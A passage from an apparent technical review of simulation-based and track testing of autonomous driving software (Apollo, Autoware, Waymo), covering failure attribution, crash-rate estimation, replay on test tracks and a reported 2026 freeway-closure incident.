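- *Perception.* It compares the detected boxes with the true ones and gives nearby objects more weight.
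- *Prediction.* It compares each predicted path with the path the object really took. It first shifts the true path by the perception error, so that the predictor does not take the blame for a wrong starting position.
- *Planning.* It checks whether the planned path runs into the predicted position of any detected object.
- *Control.* It compares the car's actual position and speed with the plan.

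The tool attributes a crash to a module only if that module exceeded its error tolerance and the other three did not. In six-hour searches of Pylot, 47 of the 98 collisions produced by AV-Fuzzer and 190 of the 265 produced by another tool, BehAVExplor, did not meet this condition, usually because several modules had made errors.

MoDitector searches for crashes caused by a single module by rewarding errors in that module and penalising errors in the others. It found an average of 216.7 single-module crashes, compared with 79.0 for the best earlier method. It attributed 55.3 to perception, 75.3 to prediction, 71.7 to planning and 14.3 to control. These numbers do not show which module is most dangerous in traffic, because the tool targeted each one in turn and did not account for how likely the scenarios were.

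The team also measured how often an error in one module makes the whole system fail. They added random errors to one module's output in 100 runs that had gone well, and repeated the experiment three times. The table shows the average share of runs that failed, with the maximum error in brackets.

| Module | Small errors | Medium errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 3% (10% of box) | 6% (20%) | 19% (50%) |
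| Prediction | 1% (0.1 m) | 17% (0.5 m) | 45% (1 m) |
| Planning | 3% (0.1 m) | 15% (0.2 m) | 31% (0.5 m) |

The stack tolerated most small errors, but the errors were random. Sadeghi and colleagues showed that a search can do more damage with errors of the same size by timing them well.

The blame assigned to a module also depends on how the tool measures errors. As printed, the perception formula averages only over detected objects, so a vehicle that the detector misses completely may not count as an error. Because of the distance weighting, a detector with perfect bounding boxes still gets an error score of 0.5 out of 1 if every vehicle is halfway to the edge of the sensor's range. The planning test is lenient, because a path that passes a few centimetres from another vehicle counts as correct.

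AST could use the same checks. It can replay the crash it found while the tester records each module's output, provided the stack behaves the same way each time.

### Eight driving systems in four kinds of scene

Li, Sifakis and colleagues compared eight systems at merges, lane changes and two kinds of intersection, using tests that always leave the car a safe option. They chose the tests by difficulty, without considering how likely the situations were. The table gives their results for the two best-known modular stacks. A "misjudged gap" is a failure at the boundary between waiting and going, typically because the software overestimated how quickly the car could clear the other vehicle's path.

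| Scene | Apollo | Autoware |
|---|---|---|
| Merge with a yield sign | Misjudged gap in 0.8% of tests, needless waiting in 12.7% | Misjudged gap in 18.0% |
| Lane change | Misjudged gap in 29.4%, unsafe in an easier case in 3.9% | Never changed lanes |
| Intersection with yield signs | Misjudged gap in 55.4% | Misjudged gap in 61.2% |
| Intersection with traffic lights | Misjudged gap in 27.9% | Misjudged gap in 16.7% |

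All eight systems misjudged gaps in at least one kind of scene. The high failure rates partly reflect the choice of tests, many of which were close to the limit of what the car could do. Difficulty does not explain every failure, because the driving software supplied with the LGSVL simulator failed the safety tests at traffic lights from all four starting positions, however much room the other vehicles left.

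The team also found that a car's behaviour can depend on how it reached its present speed and position. Apollo and Autoware each braked to a stop from 30 m/s. When a second test started them at 27.5 m/s, Apollo needed 26.0 m more to stop, and Autoware 22.1 m more, than each had needed after slowing to that speed in the first test. Seven of the eight systems showed this inconsistency.

This matters for AST methods that start a run partway through, such as the backward algorithm. If the simulator restores the car's position and speed but not its software's memory, the car may brake differently, and the search may find a crash that would not happen in the full run. Replaying all the disturbances from the start avoids this problem.

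### A crash rate for Autoware

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) do take likelihood into account in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in a simulated copy of Mcity, a test facility at the University of Michigan. They gave the software the true positions of all other road users, so perception errors did not affect the results.

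The first of their two tests resembles a driving exam with 14 scenarios. For each, the team calculated how hard the car would have to brake or accelerate to avoid a crash and compared this with recorded human driving. They left out the trivial and impossible cases and chose more of the difficult ones. They ran each case three times, and Autoware failed the whole scenario if it had a collision in any run.

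Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. Across all 14, it failed 224 of 723 cases (31%). It avoided the pedestrian in all 50 cases at a marked crosswalk but hit the pedestrian in 26 of 33 cases elsewhere on the road. In one of these, the pedestrian started 14.7 m away, a distance the team considered low risk, but Autoware braked only when very close to the pedestrian and never harder than 2.5 m/s². In another scenario, it reacted within a second to a vehicle turning left across its path but braked at no more than 3 m/s² when it needed over 4.3 m/s².

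The second test, unlike the exam, weights cases by how often they occur. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a route with intersections and roundabouts, among simulated drivers who occasionally overlooked other vehicles or traffic signals. At dangerous moments, the simulator made the most threatening driver far more likely to do something hazardous. The team then corrected for this with importance sampling, using the probability of every driver's actions.

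Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or about one crash every 330 miles. The rate for human drivers in Michigan is 3.00 × 10⁻⁶, about a thousand times lower. The simulated human drivers crashed at almost the same rate as real ones, but this is only weak support for the simulation, because Liu and colleagues had tuned the drivers' lapses to Michigan crash data. The estimate for Autoware excludes laps in which it got stuck.

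The laps did expose one such fault, in which Autoware planned a new path and then stopped permanently after another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular angle. Its developers fixed the fault after the team reported it. Autoware also stopped at a green light for a vehicle that was approaching a red one, because its predictor did not account for traffic lights. In roundabouts, Autoware did not slow down for aggressive drivers until they had entered its path.

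### Replaying simulated failures on a test track

A simulated failure is more convincing if a real car repeats it. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether simulated failures recur in a real car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using Apollo 3.5 and a pedestrian dummy at GoMentum Station, a test facility in California. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian walks into the road at 1 m/s, hesitates and then continues.

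They first ran 1,294 simulations, varying the pedestrian's start time, distance walked before stopping and length of hesitation. They drew all three values evenly from fixed ranges, without weighting them by how people really cross. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, which happened in 2% of runs. They then chose seven cases and ran each several times on the track.

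| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the five repeated failures was a collision with the dummy. The simulator clearly helped pick out dangerous cases, but eight runs are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of failures that repeat would be about 25% to 91%.

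The failures that recurred did not always have the same cause. In one run of the first unsafe case, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second and hit it. In another, it detected the dummy but kept switching between yielding and driving on. In the second case, one failure came from a prediction that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and two came from the planner. An unsafe result on the track therefore confirms that the situation is dangerous for Apollo, but not that the fault found in simulation is the right one.

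Some of the variation came from the equipment, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. In one case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five runs. When Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four track runs with the recorded timing, the car's path still differed from the real one by about a metre on average, much more than repeated simulations differed from each other.

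An AST failure would be harder to replay. The dummy could only walk in a straight line and pause, whereas AST can change a pedestrian's acceleration ten times a second. A tester can also produce a chosen sensor error at a chosen moment only by altering the sensor's data before the software receives it. Setting up even this simple scene took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day.

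In later track tests, Liu and colleagues drove a real car with Autoware around Mcity among virtual vehicles, again giving the software the true positions. They saw several kinds of crash that also occurred in simulation, but did not report how many simulated failures recurred, so the tests do not give a comparable share. In a separate test, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed all ten cases, five of which had a pedestrian dummy crossing away from a crosswalk.

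### How Waymo chooses its scenarios

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, 2026) describes one of the main safety tests used by Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service. Waymo collects scenarios in which another road user creates a conflict and the car must act urgently. The scenarios come from data on human driving, Waymo's own test driving, and experts who know the product and the area where it will operate. Waymo then simulates them, using either sensor data from a test track or real roads, or simulated sensor data. It compares the resulting collisions and serious injuries with those of a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the conflict.

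Waymo bases its scenarios on events that have happened or that an expert considers plausible, which helps to exclude very unlikely cases. AST starts from a scene and searches for events that make the car under test fail. It can find unlucky combinations that no record contains, but the chosen scene and disturbances may leave out common hazards. A combined method could take scenes from a scenario library and use AST to vary what happens in them.

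Kusano reports that the library converges to a representative set for a given operating area as Waymo adds scenarios. The set covers conflicts in which the Waymo car responds to someone else's action, so problems that the car creates itself need a different test.

### The freeway closure of November 2026

In 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). On November 11, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The company says no collisions or injuries resulted.

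The automotive AST searches described so far would not have found this failure. They vary how road users move or what the sensors measure, but they do not close a lane or put a police cordon across a road. Most also count only collisions as failures, so a car that drove through a closure without hitting anything would pass.

A tester could add a closure to the simulator and count entering it as a failure. AST could then search for the most likely conditions that make the car enter it, such as a fallen cone or a truck that hides the first sign. But several cars made the same mistake, which suggests that it did not require a rare sequence of disturbances. If so, one ordinary run through the closure might have revealed the fault.
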